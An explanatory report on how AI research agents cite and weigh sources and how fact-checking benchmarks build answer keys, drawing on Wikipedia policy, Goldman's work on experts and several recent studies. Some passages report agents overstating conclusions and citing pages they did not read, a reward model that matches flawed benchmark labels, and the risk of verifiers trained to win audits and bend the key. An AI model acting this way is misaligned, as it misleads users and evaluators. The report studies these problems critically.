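3. A language model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss. For a conclusion about fasting and diabetes, these might include weight loss, insulin use and safety.
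4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point appear together whichever side they favour.
5. GPT-5 judges how much the conclusion would have to change to represent the evidence faithfully, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

A score of 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and 2 means it needs a caveat. A score of 3 means its main direction is right but its scope or certainty must change. A score of 4 means it needs to be substantially narrower or to present the evidence as mixed, and 5 means it needs replacing. In a report that cited the mixed evidence on fasting, the conclusion "fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes" would probably score at least 3.

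This differs from ConflictScore, which labels each document as supporting or contradicting a claim. Every cited document could support part of a conclusion and still contain limits that the report leaves out.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. They count a conclusion as materially overstated if it scores 3 or more and severely overstated if it scores 4 or 5. The table gives each system's range across the four sets.

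| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The lowest of the 28 results was 22.6%, for Luna on 18 questions from DeepResearch Bench II. When asked which of two approaches was more promising, systems often dropped qualifications to justify a choice.

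To check the scores, two of the researchers independently rated 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first rater almost as often, giving the same score on 56% of conclusions and coming within one point on 93%. But the first rater agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's judgments that a conclusion was materially overstated. The rates in the table are therefore uncertain, and GPT-5 may also have missed some overstatements.

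The choice of judge also affects the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same conclusions more harshly than GPT-5 did and agreed less with the human rater. But in this sample, all three models and the human ranked Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini Deep Research third. This makes the ranking more trustworthy than the exact percentages, and it is some evidence that GPT-5 wasn't simply favouring another OpenAI model.

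One likely cause of smoothing is that agents read little of what they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically excerpts of about 585 characters. A study's main finding may fit in such an excerpt, but its limitations often will not.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either the documents or the instructions alone worked much less well. This may help explain why instructions to hedge did so little in the ConflictScore experiments, though those models were given conflicting documents.

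SmoothScore can't detect evidence that a report does not cite. If an agent found ten studies and cited only the three that agreed with its conclusion, the conclusion could score a perfect 1. On the largest set of questions, Luna and Sol cited about ten documents per report, while Gemini cited 39, so the skeptical agent had far more text to search for exceptions when it checked Gemini's reports. But within each system, reports with more citations were not consistently more smoothed. A full test of fairness would also have to search for relevant evidence outside the report.

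### What a reader can infer from a citation

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Readers who don't click see only that a citation is there, which is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. How weak it is depends on the system.

Checking that a cited page is on topic does little to show whether it supports the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' results, the cited page supported 48% of GPT-5.4's claims and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Assuming every supporting page was also on topic, those shares rise only to 51% and 80% among claims whose cited page was on topic. Most unsupported claims come with a working link to a relevant page, so the reader has to look for a passage that supports the claim.

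A reader can check that a cited source supports a claim by finding the relevant passage, but this doesn't show that the model read the source or that the source is right. One good page may be enough to confirm a date. For a broad conclusion, such as that a treatment works, the reader also needs to check the other cited sources for limits on that conclusion and look for good studies that the answer leaves out.

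## Whether relying on sources avoids deciding what is true

Supporters of attribution hope to avoid deciding what is true, but critics reply that they only move the decision to the choice of sources. Some page on the web supports almost any claim, so a chatbot that may cite any page can say almost anything. If it may cite only some pages, someone has to choose them. A person who prefers the University of Warsaw's history page to a travel guide presumably believes that universities are usually right about their own founding, which is a belief about truth. Factuality scores similarly depend on the texts used to check claims.

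Rashkin and colleagues partly accept this. Their "according to" test does not evaluate the source, but they expect that a real system might select sources for their trustworthiness. Leaving the choice to readers does not avoid the problem either, because a search engine picks a few pages out of millions before the reader sees any.

### Judging the source instead of the claim

Supporters can reply that judging a source's record is easier than judging every claim. Suppose someone checks 100 randomly chosen claims from a newspaper and finds that 90 are correct. The newspaper's overall accuracy is then probably between about 83% and 95%, and that estimate is useful for thousands of later claims on similar subjects. The checker can also publish the rating before anyone knows which side of a future dispute it will favour, which makes it harder to pick sources for their conclusions.

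Rating a newspaper on 100 of its claims still requires someone to find out whether those claims are true. This takes fewer judgments than checking every claim, and people can make them where the facts are easy to establish. But a newspaper that is reliable about election dates may be unreliable about the causes of inflation, where its record is much harder to check. The rating also doesn't show which of its next 100 claims will be wrong.

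### "Verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia has long relied on sources because its volunteer editors often can't judge a subject themselves. Its verifiability policy requires a reliable, published source for everything in an article. Even an editor who is sure that something is true must wait until such a source has published it. The policy once expressed this as "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth".

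Wikipedia's verifiability rule gives strangers a way to settle arguments. *Verifiability, and truth*, a Wikipedia essay that criticises the rule's old wording, concedes that editors' lives are easier when they "pass the buck on to third parties" instead of fighting over what each of them believes. But it argues that reliable sources make mistakes, which then appear in articles. It recommends that editors make sure a source is correct as well as reliable, for example by looking up the source's own sources.

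In the *verifiability rfc* of October 2011, editors debated a new wording of Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which used the phrase "verifiability, not truth". Critics thought the phrase seemed to permit falsehoods as long as someone had published them. One editor agreed with the idea but said its wording had caused too much difficulty. Another would accept a longer explanation only if the phrase stayed. Editors eventually moved it to a footnote, but the policy still requires a published source. The policy also lets editors agree to leave out sourced information, so they can still omit a published claim they believe is wrong.

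The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse ran into the rule after years of research on the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago and the trial that followed. In *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), he recalls trying to correct the Wikipedia article's claim that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing. He cited primary sources from his research, but other editors undid his changes within minutes, according to ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia, Truth, Verifiability And 'Undue Weight'*.

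Another Wikipedia rule, on "undue weight", requires articles to present the majority view and significant minority views in rough proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Articles may leave out the views of tiny minorities. This protects readers from false balance, but it also works against a historian with a new finding, who begins as a tiny minority. Editors who can't judge the evidence can't easily tell such a historian from a crank. Since most people who contradict the published histories are probably wrong, the rule may prevent more errors than it causes. MIT Technology Review's *The Privilege of Being Wrong* (2008) summarises an article in which Simson Garfinkel describes the result as "received truth", meaning the consensus view of a subject.

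### How Wikipedia rates sources

The policy calls for sources "with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy", so choosing a source still requires a judgment about truth. Editors consider the work itself, its author, the publication and the publisher. They also consider the claim, since a good newspaper is not a reliable source for medicine, and an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources.

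Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a public list of ratings for sources that they often argue about. The ratings run from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted", and many apply only to certain subjects or periods:

| Source | Subject or period | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Post* | Entertainment | Marginally reliable |
| *New York Post* | Other subjects | Generally unreliable |
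| CNET, a technology site | Before October 2020 | Generally reliable |
| CNET | October 2020 to October 2022, under a new owner | No consensus |
| CNET | Since November 2022, when it began using AI to write articles | Generally unreliable |
| Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish advocacy group | Hate groups and extremism in the US | Generally reliable |
| Anti-Defamation League | The Israeli–Palestinian conflict | Generally unreliable |

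Wikipedia's source ratings affect what editors cite. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that after editors blacklisted a source or largely prohibited its use, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two-thirds. This does not show that the articles became more accurate. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that classifying sources helped to turn Wikipedia against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, but also gave it a reputation for leaning liberal in US politics.

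Editors still disagree about many ratings, especially when they must separate a source's bias from its accuracy. In 2010 they decided that Fox News was biased but generally reliable. By June 2024, after debates involving more than 100 editors, they rated it generally unreliable on politics and science. The decision on the Anti-Defamation League took 120 editors two months, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised it. Conservative groups in the US call the list a blacklist of right-wing outlets.

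The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, while the English Wikipedia largely prohibits it. Both require reliable sources, so the requirement alone doesn't settle which sources to trust. But arguing once about a newspaper takes less work than arguing about each claim it publishes, and anyone can read the archived discussions to see how editors reached its rating.

### A novice and two experts

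Wikipedia's editors face a version of a problem that philosophers have studied. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who disagree, when the novice doesn't know enough to judge the question directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

1. The experts' arguments. A novice may be unable to check the premises but can notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other never does. This can mislead, because a skilled debater may only look better informed.
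2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Other experts' assessments of the two, including degrees and professional qualifications.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.
5. Track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. To assess one, a novice has to know which of an expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious later. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that novices don't. A novice can then give some trust to the people this expert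 has trained or recommends.

This supports the idea that people can rate sources without being experts. It works best for weather forecasts, repairs and medical treatments with quick results. It helps less with the Haymarket trial, because no future event will show the public what the prosecution proved in 1886. Even where records exist, a novice, such as a juror listening to two expert witnesses, may be unable to get them. Goldman calls the conclusion "decidedly mixed". Some later philosophers are more pessimistic and argue that applying these tests well enough to answer the sceptic takes expertise.

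### Independent sources and copies

Agreement from other experts is the easiest of these to count, but the count can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Suppose that a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and that a source which is right 80% of the time says yes. The probability of yes is now 80%. A second source, also right 80% of the time, then says yes independently, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to the first source's mistakes:

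chance that both say yes if the answer is yes: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

chance that both say yes if the answer is no: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

probability of yes = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

If the second source copies the first, it says yes whether the first is right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the probability at 80%. If it copies half the time and otherwise checks for itself, its agreement raises the probability to 86%. Goldman's general condition is that a second opinion adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

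Copies can also make a weak source seem to outweigh a better one. Suppose the 80% source says yes and nine web pages say no, all copied from one source that is right 60% of the time. The probability of yes is still 73%. Someone who mistook the nine pages for independent sources, each right 60% of the time, would put it at 9%. Wikipedia's rule on weight has the same weakness, since a view can be prominent in reliable sources only because they all repeat one early account.

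*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. For example, a follower who carefully chose which expert to copy might add some evidence, since the choice suggests that the expert is good. A report in a newspaper that reprints only the most reliable agencies may be better evidence than a report in one that reprints anything.

Copying can be hard to notice. In 2008 a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. Hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some university press books repeated it, and Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers. The nickname stayed in the article for six years. Wikipedia's policy forbids citing publications that rely on Wikipedia, but editors can enforce this only if they recognise the copy. AI may make that harder by rewording one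 claim for many pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines that checks their citations for AI-generated pages, cites a count by the company NewsGuard of 2,089 news websites with undisclosed AI-generated content.

### How models choose between conflicting sources

A chatbot that searches the web is in much the same position as Goldman's novice. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied how 2023 models, including GPT-4, chose between web passages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. It measured how often a model sided with each passage, then tested how edits to the passages changed the results.

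Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more neutral did not make the models more likely to follow it, and sometimes made them less likely to. Adding a sentence that said the text was about the question made them substantially more likely to follow it. The models therefore seemed to follow relevance more than signs of quality. But Wan and colleagues did not give them the pages' addresses or dates, so the models often had little information about who had written a passage or when.

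Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how naming a source affects a model's answer. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or other subject that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not know the answer from training. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how this changed the probability of each answer. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users. All 13 models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

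Repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting answer from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Social media evidence | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 34 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30 points |
| One table that names both users | 6 points |

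A second user could add some evidence, but a second copy from the same user adds none, so the middle figure should be close to zero. The first and last figures should be equal, because both involve two users agreeing. The models apparently responded to repeated text much more than to the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and prompting it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79% and kept most of the model's original preferences.

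All 13 models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Agents that can reason and look up a source's record might do better. Asking a model which of two sources is more credible does not reliably show which one it will favour. When Schuster and colleagues did this, the answer contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

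Models may also fail to become less certain when sources conflict. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the effect was not statistically significant. When Schuster and colleagues let models say that a question couldn't be answered, most models rarely did so, even though they had no good way to tell which of the conflicting tables was right.

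In AI search, a search engine usually narrows down the sources before the model reads anything. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits of ordinary search engines, which found that news results came mostly from a few popular outlets and seldom from low-credibility sources, and that Google tended to show more left-leaning outlets.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that, of the search engines it compared, Gemini and Grok drew on the fewest distinct websites. It argues that Gemini's short lists of sources concentrate users' attention on a narrow, politically skewed set. The paper's political scores come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, so even this audit relied on someone else's judgment of sources.

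Wikipedia's editors publicly explain their ratings of sources, but a model's preferences among sources come largely from its training data, without any public explanation. Schuster and colleagues do not propose a correct ranking, because they think no ranking is right in every context. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture an institution and that members of a marginalised group can sometimes be more credible than the official account.

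## How an answer key can be built when people disagree or err

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with an answer key, which usually has one label per claim. Someone has to choose that label even when fact-checkers would disagree about the claim or annotators would read the source differently. Some labels will also be simply wrong, and a verifier that judges those claims correctly will lose points.

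### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a verifier labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Let a be its true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels in the key, and assume that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. The verifier gets a point when it and the key are both right. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because with only two labels they must then match:

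score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of the labels they examined were wrong. With e = 0.067, the scores would be:

| True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 76.0% |

Measured accuracy gaps between verifiers shrink to 1 − 2e times their true size, here 0.866, so a true gap of 10 percentage points becomes 8.7. Close verifiers are harder to tell apart, but their order stays the same apart from random variation. Anyone who knows e can calculate the true accuracy from the measured accuracy.

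Wrong labels do more harm when a verifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators, for example because it learned from labels written under the same guidelines. A verifier that repeats every annotator error scores 100%, although its true accuracy is only 93.3%, and it ranks above a perfect verifier. If e is the share of wrong labels, two verifiers with the same true accuracy can score up to 2e apart, or 13.4 points, so knowing e is not enough to correct their scores.

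Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that may have learned such errors. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones, a pattern that suggests the answer key is at fault. Six of the models were reward models, which developers use to rate answers when they train other models. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, and the benchmarks draw on similar collections, so the suspect labels may have been in its training data. Land and Bikel think tuning the model to do well on the benchmarks could also explain the result.

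Many of the wrong labels came from automatic rules or older datasets rather than from careless annotators. In one case, the answer labeled as better on business etiquette in Japan said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The method finds labels worth checking with little effort, but it assumes that the strongest models are right. If they all made the same mistake, it would flag a correct label.

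### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Specialists can be wrong much more than 6.7% of the time when claims are difficult. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD students checked claims from deep research reports in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student had published in their field and wrote six research questions about it. Deep research agents answered the questions, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students.

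The students checked about 40 claims per report against the wider literature, not just the sources the report cited. Among these claims, the researchers had hidden 143 test claims with known labels. Twenty-three were narrow, true claims that the researchers had checked against the cited source, and the other 120 were sentences from the reports, altered to make them false. For example, one report said that about one in 1,000 bacterial cells in certain soils carries an antibiotic resistance gene, and the researchers changed this to one in 300. The students knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them for full pay.

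Working alone, the students labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly, or 87 of 143. Huang and colleagues conclude that specialists are unreliable when they label such claims once and on their own. They propose using them as auditors instead, in a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. The benchmark starts with a label for each claim, and the experts add a written reason for it in later rounds.
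2. A verifier, called the challenger, judges every claim.
3. Where its verdict differs from the current label, the challenger submits its verdict with evidence and an argument.
4. An auditor compares this with the case for the current label and accepts the challenge only if it is stronger.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
6. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

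Suppose a specialist found only the mistaken travel guide and labelled "the University of Warsaw was founded in 1816" as unsupported. A challenger that found the university's history page would lose a point under an ordinary key. Under audit-then-score, the challenger can submit the page, and the label changes before scoring if the auditor accepts it.

The students audited three challengers, each stronger than the one before. The students' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. Huang and colleagues count four rounds because they include the one in which the students worked alone. The number of claims that needed expert work fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round, and the three audits together took about a third of the experts' time.

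### What the test claims measure

Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so answering "unsupported" every time would score 84%, far better than the students did alone and slightly better than they did after the first audit. (The researchers aimed for four unsupported claims to each supported one, which would have made it 80%.) The students' 60.8% therefore mainly reflects how many planted errors they missed, which must be between 33 and 56 of the 120, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they got right.

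The 60.8% figure is a poor estimate of how often specialists' labels are right in general. In the rest of the test set, only 27% of claims were unsupported. If the students recognised all the true claims there and caught real errors as often as planted ones, their accuracy would be about 87%. This is only a rough guide, because planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. The improvement from auditing is more convincing, because the students can't have reached 90.9% simply by learning to reject everything. They must have caught at least 107 of the planted errors and accepted at least ten of the true claims.

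Another concern is that a fluent but wrong argument might persuade an auditor. Huang and colleagues report how often the auditors changed their minds, and their percentages correspond to these counts for the first audit:

| Student alone | Challenger | Claims | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

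The students accepted 32 of 40 correct challenges (80%) but only 4 of the 23 that disputed a correct label (17%), so they were clearly weighing the arguments. However, 23 cases is a small sample, and this challenger was the weakest of the three and had not been trained to win audits. A developer who wanted a high score could train a verifier to argue persuasively, because each successful challenge changes the key in the verifier's favour.

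The last row of the table shows a limit of the procedure. Auditors look only at disputed labels, so nobody reviews a mistake that the student and the challenger share. A later challenger may catch it, but a mistake that all verifiers make will stay in the key. The study also had no comparison group that rechecked the disputed claims without seeing an argument, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look or from knowing that a label was disputed.

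Every planted error has a known answer, so the test shows that auditing corrects mistakes, but not that it settles questions on which specialists disagree. Huang and colleagues had only one specialist for each report because, in a pilot, people with even slightly different expertise tended to defer to the main annotator. When the specialists reviewed their labels about a month later and could see the verifiers' arguments, they made the same decision 92.7% of the time. This suggests that each specialist was fairly consistent, but another specialist might have decided differently.

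The procedure can also favour verifiers that helped to build the key. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, was the challenger in the second and third audits. Using GPT-4.1, it then scored 83.4% against the finished key, while the best rival, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1%. The researchers did not let GPT-Researcher challenge any labels because it had not beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. If 9% of all labels were still wrong, mistakes shared by the key and one verifier could, in the most extreme case, produce an 18-point gap between equally good verifiers. DeepFact-Eval is probably better, since it also led on the hidden claims, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

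### Majority vote

The usual way to deal with mistakes is to ask several people and take the most common answer. For three independent raters who are each right with probability p, the chance that at least two are right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters are each right 60.8% of the time, their majority is right 65.9% of the time. Matching the 90.9% that the specialists reached by auditing would take almost 40 such raters. Voting works much better with good raters. If three raters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time.

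Real raters are rarely independent, since they often use the same search engine and find the same pages. If 60.8% of claims are so easy that every rater gets them right, and the rest are so hard that every rater gets them wrong, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Voting can even reduce accuracy when a popular but mistaken page misleads the raters. If each rater has only a 40% chance of being right about a claim, the majority will be right only 35% of the time.

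Voting also hides disagreement among annotators when a claim has two reasonable readings. Publishing the full distribution of labels would show this disagreement. SimpleQA instead drops ambiguous questions.

### Rules for sources, dates and conflicting labels

Annotators can avoid some disagreements if they work under the same conditions. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues did this for a Japanese benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026). They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. They had language models answer them and split the answers into 1,913 claims.

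Three professional annotators judged every claim as of a stated date, which matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. They all received the same web pages, up to ten per claim. The pages came from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including those of newspapers, listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites, as well as whole classes of official domains such as the government's. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might have revealed the verdict.

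Each annotator labelled a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Niwa and colleagues then combined the three labels by rule:

- "Supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information".
- If "supported" and "refuted" conflict, the majority wins.
- A claim counts as impossible to evaluate only if all three annotators say so. Most of the 175 such claims would be value judgments, vague comparisons or remarks by a model about itself.

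These rules settled 98% of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. The 98% can include labels on which annotators disagreed. If one annotator chooses "supported" and two choose "not enough information", the rule makes the label "supported". Whether a text contains enough information was the most common disagreement in Thorne and colleagues' study of support, so the rule may hide many disagreements of this kind.

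Niwa and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that "supported" and "refuted" labels come with evidence. Whether it beats a majority vote depends on which is more common, missing evidence or seeing support where there is none. If each of three annotators independently has a 30% chance of missing a relevant passage, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time, while a majority will miss it 21.6% of the time. But if the pages do not settle the claim and each annotator independently has a 5% chance of seeing support that isn't there, the rule will produce a wrong label 14.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a majority vote.

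As a check, two new annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both labels matched the key for 94% of the claims. Because the annotators were given the passage behind the original judgment, this tested whether people interpret the same passage alike, not whether they would have chosen that passage.

The list of approved sources also settles questions that people might dispute. For example, it allows companies' own websites, which are sensible evidence for whether a product has a certain feature but less so for whether it works. But Niwa and colleagues publish the list, so others can see which sources they trusted and build a different one.

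They also recorded how important each claim was to the question. All six models they tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate overall, at 74.6%, but on direct answers it scored 67.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 70.7%. An answer key that gives every claim the same weight can therefore mislead even if all its labels are correct.

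### Letting a model overrule people

If a verifier is more accurate than the annotators, one could trust the verifier where they disagree. The best-known argument for this comes from Google DeepMind's tests of SAFE, which checks claims with Google searches. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If the sample is typical and both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the raters at most 79%. Any mistakes they shared would lower both figures. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the raters.

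DeepMind's researchers called this "superhuman" performance. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker", and compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that SAFE should be compared with expert fact-checkers and that readers need to know more about the raters' qualifications, pay and methods.

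Access to evidence may matter as much as expertise. Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and had them pass a two-hour test. However, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the freelancers could use only preset Wikipedia pages. An actor's page may not name the director of one of the actor's films, even though the film's page does. A program that searches the web can therefore be more accurate than a careful person who is allowed to read only the actor's page.

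Zhao and colleagues let three annotators use the whole internet to check 786 facts from biographies, and treated the majority verdict as correct. SAFE matched that verdict on 84.5% of the facts. The FActScore program, which checks facts against a single Wikipedia page, matched it on only 70.0%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which tries Wikipedia first and then Google, matched it on 89.3%. These figures measure how closely each program matched people with good access to evidence, but they can't show that a program was better than those people, because every disagreement counts against the program.

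Finding out who is right requires reviewing the disagreements. Huang and colleagues did this for ExpertQA, whose experts had each judged answers to their own questions. They took 200 claims that the experts had labelled definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and the verdicts of the verifier DeepFact-Eval differed from 90 of the labels. New specialists, who saw neither the labels nor the verdicts, judged 30 of the disputed claims and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This is strong evidence that many of the disputed labels were doubtful. But the new specialists could use language models, which might have led them to the same answers as the verifier.

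The roles can also be reversed, with models doing the labelling and a person settling their disagreements. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) labelled 800 claims that reviewers made about scientific papers this way. Two models read the discussion between authors and reviewers and gave each claim one of four labels, from "supported" to "not determined". The resulting labels matched the consensus of two human annotators on 90.3% of the 300 claims the annotators checked.

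The same two models also labelled all 800 claims using the papers themselves as the reference, and a person again settled their disagreements. These labels matched the discussion-based ones for only 175 claims, or 22%, about what chance would produce given how often each label occurs. People and models largely agreed about what a discussion showed, but changing the reference from the discussion to the paper changed most of the labels, so the reference has to be clear whoever does the labelling.

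### Worlds whose facts are fixed

Another approach is to test models in small artificial worlds where a program can determine every fact, which leaves annotators nothing to disagree about. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with chess positions and with gridworlds, which are simple maps where an agent moves among objects, doors, fires and floods. The program that runs the map can compute where an object is or which tiles will soon be under water, and a chess engine can compute whether a piece is defended. When a signpost contradicts what the model has observed, the observation is treated as correct under the rules.

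In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what it could see directly, but on 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what an action will lead to. These errors can't come from a biased source or an outdated page, so researchers can look for their cause in the model or in how they presented the map.

The benchmark also has a more realistic part, based on logs of an agent doing software tasks on a Linux computer, but its answer key is less reliable. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, using records of how the files had changed, and rated how clearly the log answered each one. The researchers kept only questions with the top clarity rating. GPT-5.5 was marked wrong on 5.9% of these overall, but on 23.1% of those that tested whether it recognised the limits of the evidence. Human annotators often disagree about those limits too, so the key may be wrong on some of these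 questions.

These results also may not generalize to other tasks. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar error rates in the gridworlds (5.0% and 6.4%), but in chess GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.3% of questions and Opus on 24.7%. If results differ this much between two artificial worlds, neither is a good guide to how often a model will be wrong on medical questions, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes.

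### Choosing a method by the cause of disagreement

People disagree about claims for different reasons, and each method deals with only some of them:

| Method | What it can remove | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Occasional slips | Ambiguous claims, and mistakes that most raters share |
| Fixed sources and dates, with rules for combining labels | Differences in evidence, and changes in the facts | Doubt about whether the evidence is enough, and disputes over which sources to trust |
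| Audit-then-score | Slips and missed evidence | Mistakes that annotator and challenger share, and disagreement between specialists |
| Letting a model overrule people | Slips and missed evidence | The model's own mistakes, and its choice between possible readings |
| Artificial worlds | Nearly all disagreement | How models handle the disputes that arise outside such worlds |

None of these methods can settle a value judgment, such as whether the national debt is dangerously large. They also can't make specialists agree when they weigh the same evidence differently.

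But the methods can be combined. The makers of a benchmark could put a date on each claim, give all annotators the same evidence, and have at least two specialists audit every disputed label. If the specialists still disagreed, the key could record how they split instead of a single answer. New specialists should also recheck a random sample of the undisputed labels, because an audit of disputes alone would miss any mistake that all the annotators made.
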